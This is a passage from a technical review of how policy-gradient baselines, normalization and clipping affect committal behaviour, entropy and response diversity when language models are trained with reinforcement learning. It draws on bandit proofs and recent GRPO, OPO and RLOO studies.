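The proof uses the same rewards but starts with all three arms equally likely. The minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57, below the second-best reward of 0.7, so each draw of the 0.7 arm makes that arm more likely. If the policy keeps drawing it, the other two arms stay equally likely and the baseline falls towards the average of their rewards, 0.5. The 0.7 arm's parameter therefore keeps growing by at least a fixed amount per draw, and the chance of drawing anything else shrinks exponentially. This is fast enough that the policy has a nonzero probability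 of drawing the 0.7 arm forever.

With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, drawing the best arm raises its probability, and drawing either of the others lowers that arm's probability, which also helps the best arm. Every update therefore favors the best arm, however much the updates vary in size. Chung and colleagues conclude that whether the baseline lies above or below the second-best reward matters more than how much variance it leaves.

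In this bandit, $b^*$ is too low when it falls below 0.7, which happens exactly when the worst arm is less than 7/3 times as likely as the best one. This also helps explain the failures from the lopsided start, where $b^*$ begins at a safe 0.98. If training had followed the true natural gradient from there, $b^*$ would have dropped below 0.7 after about 166 updates, when the 0.7 arm held 63 percent of the probability. The minimum-variance baseline would then have begun to reinforce the mediocre arm just when the policy was drawing it most.

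### Experiments with many steps

A language model chooses many tokens in sequence, so results for single decisions may not transfer to it. Chung and colleagues tested longer sequences in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The policy starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms hold goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room holds a goal worth 1. Rewards lose 1 percent of their value per step, but the far goal is still worth the most, about 0.87 compared with 0.54 for the better near goal.

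They calculated the exact value of every action and again used baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$, with 50 runs each. Policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to earn less reward. With an offset of −1, they got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines kept their actions more varied and earned more reward, although they did not fully converge to the best route.

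The result was weaker with the ordinary policy gradient, where equal offsets above and below $b^*$ made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the offsets to the size of the advantages in each state, higher baselines kept entropy higher, but the policies earned less reward. They write that they do not fully understand why the two kinds of gradient differ.

### The committal rate

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, which Chung and Thomas co-wrote with Jincheng Mei and others, gives committal behaviour a number. Suppose that the same arm $a$ comes up at every draw, and track the probability left for all the other arms, $1-\pi_t(a)$. The committal rate is

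$$\kappa=\sup\Big\{c\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{c}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}.$$

If the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t^2$, the committal rate is 2, and if it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

The critical value is 1. Suppose the other arms have probability $1/t^2$ at draw $t$, starting from the second draw. The chance of never drawing any of them is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big)=\frac12.$$

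If their probability is $1/t$ instead, the chance of avoiding them all up to draw $n$ is $1/n$, which goes to zero, so the policy always tries something else eventually.

Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient adds at least a constant amount to the arm's parameter at each draw, so its committal rate is infinite. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline (the value baseline), the rate is exactly 1. As the policy concentrates on one arm, the policy's mean reward approaches that arm's reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the arm's advantage is at most $1-\pi(a)$. Each draw therefore adds less than the one before, and the parameter grows only as fast as $\log t$.

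Mei and his co-authors use this to prove that, with the value baseline and a suitably controlled step size, the natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 from any starting point, and the average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. They extend the result to problems with many steps.

They also argue that lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline. This goes slightly too far, because the variance can still be well below what it would be without the baseline, even though both grow without limit as the policy concentrates. In the three-armed bandit, when the policy gives the 0.7 arm 98 percent probability and the others 1 percent each, the value baseline cuts the variance from about 99 to 57. The proof does show that a policy can reach the best arm without bounded variance.

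The guaranteed recovery may also take a long time. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the policy began with 88 percent of its probability on the second-best arm and needed about eight million updates to escape. Language-model training usually lasts for hundreds or thousands of updates, so a policy could stay narrow for a whole run even if it would eventually recover. The proof also assumes that the algorithm uses the policy's exact mean reward, whereas RLOO and GRPO estimate it from a handful of responses.

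### How far the argument reaches

With only two arms, reducing the variance keeps the policy from committing to the worse arm. Chung and colleagues gave the arms rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1, which is committal and also makes the updates noisy. Over 100 runs of 200 steps, 5, 14 and 22 percent converged to the worse arm at three increasing step sizes. With the minimum-variance baseline, every update is a step of the same size towards the better arm.

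In the two-armed case, the sign of the offset from $b^*$ also matters when the offset is large. At any offset between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better arm. Below −1, it may choose the worse arm forever. At 1 or above, its preference for the better arm exceeds any given level at some point, but the proof does not guarantee that it stays there. Offsets of −1.5 and +1.5 therefore lead to different long-run behaviour even though they have the same variance.

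Theorem 1 shows that failure is possible, but not that it is common. The proof relies on an unbroken run of draws of the 0.7 arm. At the experiments' step size of 0.025, a policy that started with equal probabilities would have to draw that arm more than 400 times in a row before giving it a 90 percent probability. A run interrupted by other draws could have a similar effect, but the minimum-variance baseline performed very well in Chung and colleagues' trials that started with equal probabilities. The baselines differed most when the policy started out favouring bad arms, and the differences faded at small step sizes. A fine-tuned language model starts with strong preferences, but whether they are bad depends on the prompt.

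The choice of gradient matters more, since language-model developers normally use the ordinary policy gradient. Its update to a drawn arm shrinks as the arm's probability approaches 1, which gives it a committal rate of 1 even when the baseline is too low. Chung and colleagues prove that, in the two-armed bandit, the ordinary gradient converges to the better arm with any bounded baseline if the step size decreases at a suitable rate. They still saw slow learning in a three-armed bandit when the policy started with a 49 percent probability on each of the two worse arms. A few of those runs with the minimum-variance baseline had not found the best arm by the end of training.

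Even if the argument holds in full, it is a warning against replacing the mean reward with a baseline closer to $b^*$ to reduce variance, not a criticism of the baselines most developers use. RLOO and GRPO estimate the mean reward, which is usually above $b^*$ and so makes the policy slower to commit than $b^*$ would.

These bandit results also don't directly address mode collapse. Success here means that the policy ends up always choosing the single best arm, so its entropy is zero. A good baseline preserves variety during training so that the policy can find that arm. If the second arm's reward were also 1, a baseline of 0.85, the kind that guaranteed success before, would raise the probability of whichever good arm the policy drew, and the same feedback loop could make the policy settle on one of them. With the mean reward as the baseline, the advantage of both good arms would shrink toward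 zero as the policy stopped choosing the bad arm, so there would be little pressure to favor either one.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a comparable loop among correct answers in language models. Correct solutions that the policy already favours are more likely to be reinforced ("selection bias"), and they then receive disproportionately large updates ("reinforcement bias"). This analysis explains how a policy can lose diversity among answers that all earn full reward, a case that Theorem 1 does not cover.

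### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have repeated the equal-variance comparison in a language model. Such a study would estimate $b^*$, train with baselines at equal distances above and below it, and measure the diversity of the responses. The optimal token baseline of Li and colleagues could provide the estimate.

Some of the closest work uses off-policy training, in which the responses come from an older or different model. The baseline's contribution to the average gradient then no longer cancels, so changing the baseline affects what the policy learns on average as well as the noise. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux (who also co-wrote the bandit paper), Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics with rewards of 1 and −1. They varied the baseline, which changed the share of the total weight that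 fell on correct solutions. Accuracy was highest when that share was 10 to 20 percent. A baseline equal to the mean reward always gives a share of 50 percent, so the best baseline was above the mean.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) contains a close parallel to the 0.7 arm. It considers training on samples deliberately skewed towards bad outputs, with their average reward as the baseline. The policy quickly learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst, and a higher baseline helped. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), by contrast, analyses the effect of lowering the baseline below the group mean and defends it as a form of caution, arguing that failures another model produced are not particularly worth learning from.

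A better test comes from on-policy training with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. Training only on correct responses is then equivalent to using a baseline of 0, and training only on incorrect ones to using a baseline of 1. These baselines give the same average gradient as long as the responses come from the current policy. Yet in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training on correct responses alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$, whereas training on incorrect responses alone improved pass@k across the whole range of $k$.

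Chung and colleagues' account predicts this result, but the variance differed too. In the earlier example of a policy that picks the good response 80 percent of the time, a baseline of 1 gives 16 times the variance of a baseline of 0. On prompts that the policy usually answers correctly, the low baseline is therefore probably also less noisy, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a low baseline on pass@k from the effect of lower variance.

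Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, changed the baseline more gradually by replacing the group's mean reward with a quantile, controlled by a number $K$. With right-or-wrong rewards, the baseline is 1 if more than a fraction $1-K$ of the group's responses are correct, and 0 otherwise. At $K=0.2$ the baseline is usually 0, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had low entropy and limited gains in accuracy. At $K=0.8$ it is usually 1, and entropy rose, but responses grew longer, training became volatile and accuracy plateaued early.

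At the intermediate value of $K = 0.4$, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 48.2 percent, against 39.7 percent with the mean baseline. Pass@16 barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.6 percent. Wu and colleagues did not match the variance across values of $K$. Their baseline also depends on the rewards of the responses it is used to score, so the average gradient may have changed as well as the variance.

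The main complication for the committal account comes from *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study at Meta. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight on failures relative to successes. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is equivalent to shifting the baseline and rescaling the update for each prompt. For example, at a success rate of 50 percent, doubling the weight on failures is the same as raising the baseline from 0.5 to 0.67 and multiplying the update by 1.5.

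Giving successes more weight, which corresponds to a lower baseline, made entropy collapse, as the account predicts. Giving failures more weight kept entropy high and produced fast early gains, but later in training reward and pass@100 fell, and ordinary GRPO caught up. Decugis and colleagues trace the decline to changes in the model's output layer that stayed concentrated along a single direction and increasingly blocked further learning. Across their methods, entropy did not correlate with pass@100. A higher baseline can therefore keep token choices varied even as the model solves fewer problems in 100 attempts.

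## The view that lower variance preserves diversity

Chung and colleagues attribute early commitment to the baseline's value, but gradient noise can also narrow a policy by itself. In online training, a chance imbalance in one batch changes what the policy samples in the next. If this effect is large, reducing gradient variance should protect diversity. The argument is clearest when two responses are equally good, because any preference the policy develops between them must come from chance.

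### Two equally good responses

Suppose a policy chooses between responses A and B, each with a reward of 1. Both start with a probability of 50 percent, the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, and the step size is 1. Every policy earns the same reward, so the true gradient is zero everywhere.

With a baseline of 0, drawing A raises A's probability to 0.62 and drawing B lowers it to 0.38, so whichever response is drawn first becomes more likely to be drawn again. With a baseline of 1, the advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. With a baseline of 2, the drawn response becomes less likely, so the policy tends to draw the other one next and return towards an even split.

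If $p$ is the probability of A and $b$ is the baseline, the gradient variance is $(1-b)^2\,p(1-p)$. At the start, this is 0.25 for baselines of 0 and 2. It is zero for a baseline of 1, which therefore preserves variety perfectly. The sign of $1-b$ also matters, because baselines of 0 and 2 have the same initial variance but usually push the policy in opposite directions.

However, the correction with a baseline of 2 is less complete than it looks. The table shows how a second draw changes the 62–38 split between the two responses.

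| Baseline | Second draw is the likelier response (62%) | Second draw is the less likely one (38%) | Average entropy after two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71–29 | 53–47 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 53–47 | 75–25 | 0.641 |

With a baseline of 2, the second draw usually undoes most of the first. When it doesn't, it moves the policy further from an even split than any second draw does with a baseline of 0. Average entropy starts at 0.693 and falls by almost the same amount with either baseline. From any split, the two baselines produce updates with the same mean and variance. The updates differ only in skew, which matters less as the step size shrinks.

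Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They considered a model that trains on its own responses and receives a reward of 1 for each. Its parameters stay the same on average, but its expected entropy falls. Entropy is highest at an even split, so a random step in any direction lowers it.

The proof requires entropy to be concave in the parameters over the whole range of an update. In the two-response example, this holds until the split reaches about 82–18. Beyond that point, noise can raise average entropy, but the steps are also smaller. At 99–1, the gradient variance is 25 times lower than at an even split, so the policy is slow to move away from that split.

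Huang and colleagues also gave every response a reward of −1, which resembles the baseline of 2. The theorem predicts that entropy will still fall on average, even though likely responses receive most of the penalties, which might be expected to raise it. The predicted fall comes from rare but large drops, and their experiment showed such drops.

In ordinary training on right and wrong answers, the sign of the advantage does seem to matter in practice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and reports that changing the weight of those tokens controls entropy. The theorem covers only the case where the average gradient is zero, so this finding doesn't contradict it.

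### Random drift among correct answers

Biologists call the same process genetic drift. When two variants of a gene are equally useful, chance alone eventually eliminates one of them, and this happens faster in a small population.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, applied the mathematics of genetic drift to GRPO. In their model, GRPO gives all correct responses the same score, so it takes probability from wrong responses without changing the proportions among correct ones. But nothing restores those proportions after a chance disturbance. With only two responses, both correct, and batches of $B$ samples, the probability of one of them follows

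$$dp=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}\;dW,$$

where $dW$ is random noise. The average of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split, then decays like $e^{-t/B}$. The policy ends up fixed on one response, and doubling the batch size doubles the time this takes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same kind of drift when GRPO samples a finite group of responses per prompt. The typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and to $1/\sqrt G$ for a group of $G$, so going from four responses to 16 halves it.

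This drift should stop on prompts that the policy always answers correctly, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Most of the harm should therefore occur while a prompt still produces both right and wrong answers.

The claim that training is neutral among correct answers also depends on the kind of gradient. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse a flow that, like the natural policy gradient but unlike the ordinary gradient, adjusts for each response's current probability. Suppose a policy with one parameter per response gives 60 percent to correct response A, 20 percent to correct response B and 20 percent to a wrong one. The exact gradient is 0.12 for A's parameter and 0.04 for B's, so A's lead over B grows even without noise, and reducing variance cannot prevent that loss of diversity.

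### Noise between good answers and total noise

Methods such as the optimal token baseline aim to minimize total gradient variance. The drift argument concerns only one part of that variance, the noise in how the policy divides its probability among good answers. A policy that gives 40 percent probability to each of two good responses with reward 1, and 20 percent to a bad response with reward 0, illustrates the difference.

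| Baseline | Total gradient variance | Variance of the change in the log-odds between the two good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.800 |
| 0.7 ($b^*$, the minimum-variance baseline) | 0.096 | 0.072 |
| 0.8 (the mean reward) | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| 1 (the reward of a good response) | 0.154 | 0 |

Using the mean reward as the baseline, instead of no baseline, cuts the noise between the good responses by a factor of 25. Switching from the mean to the minimum-variance baseline more than doubles that noise, although total variance falls slightly. A baseline of 1 removes the noise between the good responses but makes the update from the bad response noisier.

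In this example, there is a strong case for using a baseline to reduce variance, but no support for replacing the mean reward with $b^*$. Chung and colleagues gave a similar warning based on their bandit experiments, but the danger there was settling on a worse response.

### Entropy with and without a baseline

Huang and colleagues tested the idea in language-model training by comparing runs with and without a baseline or similar advantage estimate. Runs with one lost less entropy and ended with about the same reward on the training problems. The drift account predicts this, but removing the baseline is equivalent to lowering it to zero, so committal behaviour would explain the result equally well.

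Entropy is also an imperfect measure of diversity among good answers. Huang and colleagues show that, with right-or-wrong rewards and accuracy $\rho$,

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-},$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies among right and wrong responses, and $h(\rho)$, which is at most 0.69, is the entropy of being right or wrong. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the entropy among wrong responses was usually several times that among right ones.

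Suppose incorrect answers have an entropy of 30 nats and correct answers 10 nats. If accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, total entropy falls from 20.7 to 14.5 nats even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Entropy curves are therefore easiest to interpret when the runs reach similar accuracy, as they did in the comparison with and without a baseline.

### OPO: a length-weighted baseline

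A closer test would compare two sensible baselines. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, came near to this at Microsoft Research with a method called OPO. They assumed that the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles to one another and similar in size. The squared length of a response's gradient is then proportional to its number of tokens, $l_i$, and the minimum-variance baseline becomes a length-weighted average of the rewards:

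$$b=\frac{\sum_i l_i\,r_i}{\sum_i l_i}.$$

For example, if two correct responses have 2,000 tokens each and two wrong ones have 6,000 each, the baseline is 0.25, whereas the plain mean is 0.5.

They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, then trained it with either OPO or GRPO on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Both versions sampled eight responses per problem and had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Training was exactly on-policy, meaning every update used fresh responses from the current policy. The table gives pass@k in percent, averaged over the last five checkpoints for the two trained models.

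| Test | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | OPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 94.80 | 95.10 | 95.26 |
| MATH-500 | pass@8 | 98.40 | 98.16 | 98.52 |
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 66.04 | 67.96 | 68.50 |
| AIME 2024 | pass@16 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 84.00 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 46.88 | 50.21 | 50.00 |
| AIME 2025 | pass@16 | 83.33 | 81.33 | 85.33 |

The AIME 2025 result fits the view that lower variance preserves diversity. GRPO and OPO had almost the same pass@1, but in 16 attempts GRPO solved fewer problems than the starting model and OPO solved more. The test has only 30 problems, so the four-point gap between the methods is little more than one problem. GRPO was slightly ahead at two and four attempts.

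Entropy stayed at similar levels under both methods, while the model trained with OPO had a lower KL divergence from the starting model. Hao and colleagues also calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses to the same question overlap in wording, so lower scores mean more variety. The scores were close, with OPO at 66.8 and GRPO at 66.7 on MATH-500, 64.0 and 64.5 on AIME 2024, and 63.2 and 63.9 on AIME 2025.

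The comparison does not isolate the effect of variance either, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, this division enlarges the random shifts of probability between correct answers. Any benefit of OPO could therefore come from leaving out the division. A cleaner experiment would omit the division from both methods and change only the baseline.

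In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues found a much larger gain in variety from exact on-policy training. They ran GRPO with one update per batch and with two, where the second update used slightly stale responses. The single-update version lowered Self-BLEU from 74.5 to 61.8 on MATH-500 and by 6 to 7 points on the two AIME tests. It also kept entropy higher, even though only the two-update version had an entropy bonus.

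Using fresh data is a different change from using a lower-variance baseline, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of variance. More varied wording also did not mean that the model solved more problems. On AIME 2025, pass@16 was 62.7 percent with a single update and 66.7 percent with two.

Results were more favourable to OPO's baseline in a preliminary run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where OPO had higher entropy and training reward than Reinforce++, which normalizes rewards over the whole batch. Reinforce++ uses the same baseline for easy and hard problems, so the result mainly supports computing a separate baseline for each prompt.

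### Whether OPO's baseline lowers variance

The published training curves for OPO show reward, KL divergence and entropy, but not gradient variance. Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that weighting by length reduces variance. They estimated gradient size and found that it varied widely among responses of the same length. Among responses to the same prompt, longer ones tended to have smaller gradients. If this pattern holds, OPO gives the most weight to responses that should receive the least, and its baseline could be further from $b^*$ than the plain mean is.

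Training collapsed early when length replaced the paper's own estimate of gradient size. It remained stable with that estimate and a separate baseline for each token position. The optimal token baseline also gave the highest scores. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a peak average accuracy of 30.3 percent on AIME 2025, against 27.3 for OPO, 25.3 for GRPO and 24.4 for RLOO. In a second experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter model could write and run Python code while solving problems, the optimal token baseline reached 28.1 percent and GRPO 18.5.

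These results are good evidence that lower variance can prevent failed training runs, but they provide little evidence about diversity. Li and colleagues tracked average entropy as one of several signs of a healthy run, and it remained steady with their baseline. They sampled 32 responses to each problem but reported average accuracy, not how many problems the model solved at least once. They also didn't measure how varied the responses were in wording or meaning. The steady entropy is still evidence against the idea that minimizing variance inevitably makes a policy deterministic, at least over the length of these runs.

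### Less noisy estimates of people's preferences

Noise also enters through the preference data, where a small chance imbalance in the labels can remove nearly all the variety. Suppose people like two responses equally and ten people each choose one. About a third of the time, the vote will be 7–3 or more lopsided. A reward model fitted to a 7–3 vote would put the two scores 0.85 apart. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective with $\beta=0.1$ would then favour the more popular one by about 4,800 to 1.

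Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to reduce this kind of noise. They also call their method VRPO, but it is unrelated to the VRPO for diffusion models. Before fitting the usual reward model or policy, they train a more flexible auxiliary model to predict which of two responses people prefer. The main model then minimizes

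$$L_{\text{human}}-L_{\text{aux}}^{\text{same pairs}}+L_{\text{aux}}^{\text{new pairs}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on human labels. The second is the same loss with the auxiliary model's predictions in place of those labels, and the third uses the auxiliary model's predictions on new pairs that the reference model generates. If the reference model wrote the original responses, the last two terms cancel on average. If the auxiliary model is accurate, subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the limited set of pairs.

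Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the fitted parameters when the main model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent people's true preferences exactly. They also prove that lower variance shrinks the suboptimality gap, the difference between the policy's expected reward and the best achievable. If the main model is correctly specified, the method gives no improvement with large datasets. The model is correctly specified in the ten-vote example, because a reward model with a separate score for each response can represent a tie exactly.

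The variance in these theorems is how much the fitted parameters would change with a different set of preference data, not gradient variance. A smaller gap also does not imply more diversity. If responses A and B both earn a reward of 1, a policy that always outputs A and one that splits evenly between A and B both have a gap of zero.

In experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a GPT model as the judge, the method beat DPO in 78 to 81 percent of comparisons across five sampling temperatures. These comparisons measured the quality of the responses, not their diversity.

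## The view that bias, not low variance, does the damage

An ordinary baseline makes training steadier without changing the average update. Some other steadying techniques do change it, so the policy moves towards something other than the intended objective. Standard implementations of GRPO use three of them: dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, clipping probability ratios, and putting a low-variance estimate of the KL penalty in the loss. If these techniques cause the loss of diversity, developers can keep low-variance gradients and correct only the biased parts.

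### Dividing by the standard deviation

The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions whose answers are partly a matter of chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability $\hat p$ that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The reward is $\log\hat p$ if the answer is yes and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is no. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, while stating 0.99 earns −1.39 because the penalty is so large when the answer is no.

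The algorithm scores every response in a group against the same recorded answer. Let $p$ be the true probability of yes. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the answer is yes, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities when it is no. The true advantage of stating $\hat p$ is

$$p\,\big[\log\hat p-\mu_1\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0\big].$$

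Subtracting the group mean gives this on average, up to the harmless factor of $1-1/k$. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the average in a large group is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\big[\log\hat p-\mu_1\big]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\big[\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0\big].$$

Division has changed the weights on the two outcomes, as if yes had a different probability, $\tilde p$. While the policy's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are equal and no harm results. But suppose the predictions come to cluster tightly around a value $x$. Small differences between predictions near 0.7 change $\log(1-\hat p)$ more than $\log\hat p$, so the rewards are more spread out when the answer is no. Division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right. A little calculus gives $\sigma_0/\sigma_1=x/(1-x)$,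 and therefore

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and the predictions are near 0.7, the update pushes them towards 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, then 0.97, and so on towards 1. If $p$ is below one half, the predictions move towards 0 instead. The same formula holds for the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

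Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of yes answers. Their minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. With ordinary GRPO, it learned to answer 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for those above. If true rates are spread evenly, this policy has an expected calibration error of about 0.24, which matches their result.

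They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on data from real gene-perturbation experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The test perturbations were not in the training data.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
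|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO ($\lambda=1$) | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below one half. The gene result may overstate the harm in practice, because GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training and Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late checkpoint to see where the predictions would end up.

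All four methods subtract a baseline, but only the one that also divides became overconfident, so subtracting a baseline did not cause the overconfidence here. This finding is more about calibration than diversity, though. The best policy for these tasks always states the same probability for a given question, so it also has zero entropy, and division only changed which probability the policy settled on.

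With more than two possible outcomes, division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that division replaces each outcome's true probability with one proportional to that probability divided by the outcome's reward spread. In their experiments on forecasting real events, division worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged.

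*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) comes closer to testing diversity because it examines a reward with a diversity bonus, which lets two answers both keep some of the probability. Division shifted the point where the policy settles by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rose and fell irregularly with the number of responses per prompt. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

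The mechanism that Bereket and Leskovec describe requires an outcome that varies by chance for the same prompt. A checked mathematics answer has a fixed reward, and so does a response scored by an ordinary reward model. With fixed rewards and a large group, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor. This changes how much the prompt counts in training, but not which of its responses become more likely.

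In that setting, the practical effects can be small or even helpful. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dropping both the division and the usual adjustment for response length raised accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, which is about how much results differ between random seeds. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that division helped a model learn maze problems from fewer samples, which is one reason to keep it.

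### How clipping affects rare tokens

Clipping is more directly connected to diversity because its bias acts on entropy. At the usual setting of 0.2, it limits the probability ratio to at most 1.2 for tokens with positive advantages and at least 0.8 for tokens with negative ones. These limits are the same for every token, but rare tokens reach them far more often.

Suppose an update raises the probability of the most likely next token from 90 to 93 percent. Its ratio is 1.03, well inside the limits. The other tokens together fall from 10 to 7 percent, so their average ratio is 0.7, below the lower limit. If the top token falls to 87 percent instead, the others have an average ratio of 1.3, above the upper limit. A token that starts above 83 percent can never reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

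*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two clipping limits affect entropy. The upper limit lowers entropy because it stops training from making rare tokens in good responses still more likely, while the lower limit raises entropy because it stops training from making rare tokens in bad responses still less likely.

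*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule for how updating one token changes entropy.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A token counts as likely here if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position. If one token has 90 percent and ten others have 1 percent each, $H$ is 0.56 and the threshold is 57 percent. Hao, Wang and colleagues found that most clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run involved low-probability tokens. The upper limit therefore mainly removes updates that would raise entropy, and the lower limit mainly removes updates that would lower it.

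### Training on random rewards

Rewards normally change entropy too, which makes the effect of clipping hard to isolate. Park and colleagues removed this complication by rewarding each response according to a coin flip. The average advantage of every token is then zero, and without clipping, entropy should not change to a first approximation. With clipping, their result for the natural policy gradient is

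$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big[p\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-q\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\Big].$$

$p$ is the probability that the policy draws a token past the lower limit, and $q$ is the same probability for the upper limit. $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of $-\log\pi$ over the tokens past each limit, and $-\log\pi$ is larger for rarer tokens. The constant $c$ is positive and grows with the learning rate. Since $H$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over all tokens, both brackets are positive whenever the affected tokens are rarer than average. The lower limit then raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. The ordinary policy gradient gives a similar formula.

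The signs depend on the policy's token distribution. Park and colleagues prove that the signs hold with high probability after a single update if one token has nearly all the probability. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and small updates, their condition requires that token to have about 98.7 percent of the probability. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token at least 99 percent at 63 percent of positions before training and at 86 percent after 360 steps. On the same problems, the share of such positions was 84 percent for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 50 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

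The proof therefore often applies to language models. But it doesn't cover positions where several next tokens are plausible, which matter most for diversity. The evidence for those positions comes from experiments.

In an untrained model with random parameters, all tokens are about equally likely, so both brackets in the formula should be close to zero. Park and colleagues trained such a model on random rewards for 30 epochs, and its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats. When they trained small pretrained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on random rewards with equal limits, entropy fell in all three. Removing the upper limit made entropy rise in the Qwen model. Huang and colleagues described a random drift that tends to lower entropy when the average gradient is zero, but it was evidently too weak to prevent this rise.

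They also ran a controlled test with real rewards and AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use. They gave identical copies of a model one further update on the same data in the same order, with neither limit, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. Switching on the upper limit alone lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit alone raised it by about 0.0005, averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and training batch.

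Both limits reduce the noise from extreme probability ratios, yet they push entropy in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that low variance itself does not cause the loss of diversity.

Random rewards unexpectedly improved some models' mathematics scores. One proposed explanation was that clipping's upper limit amplifies answers a model already favours. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated bounds on the clipping bias and concluded that it provides no useful learning signal. They also found that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but that lower entropy alone does not make a model more accurate.

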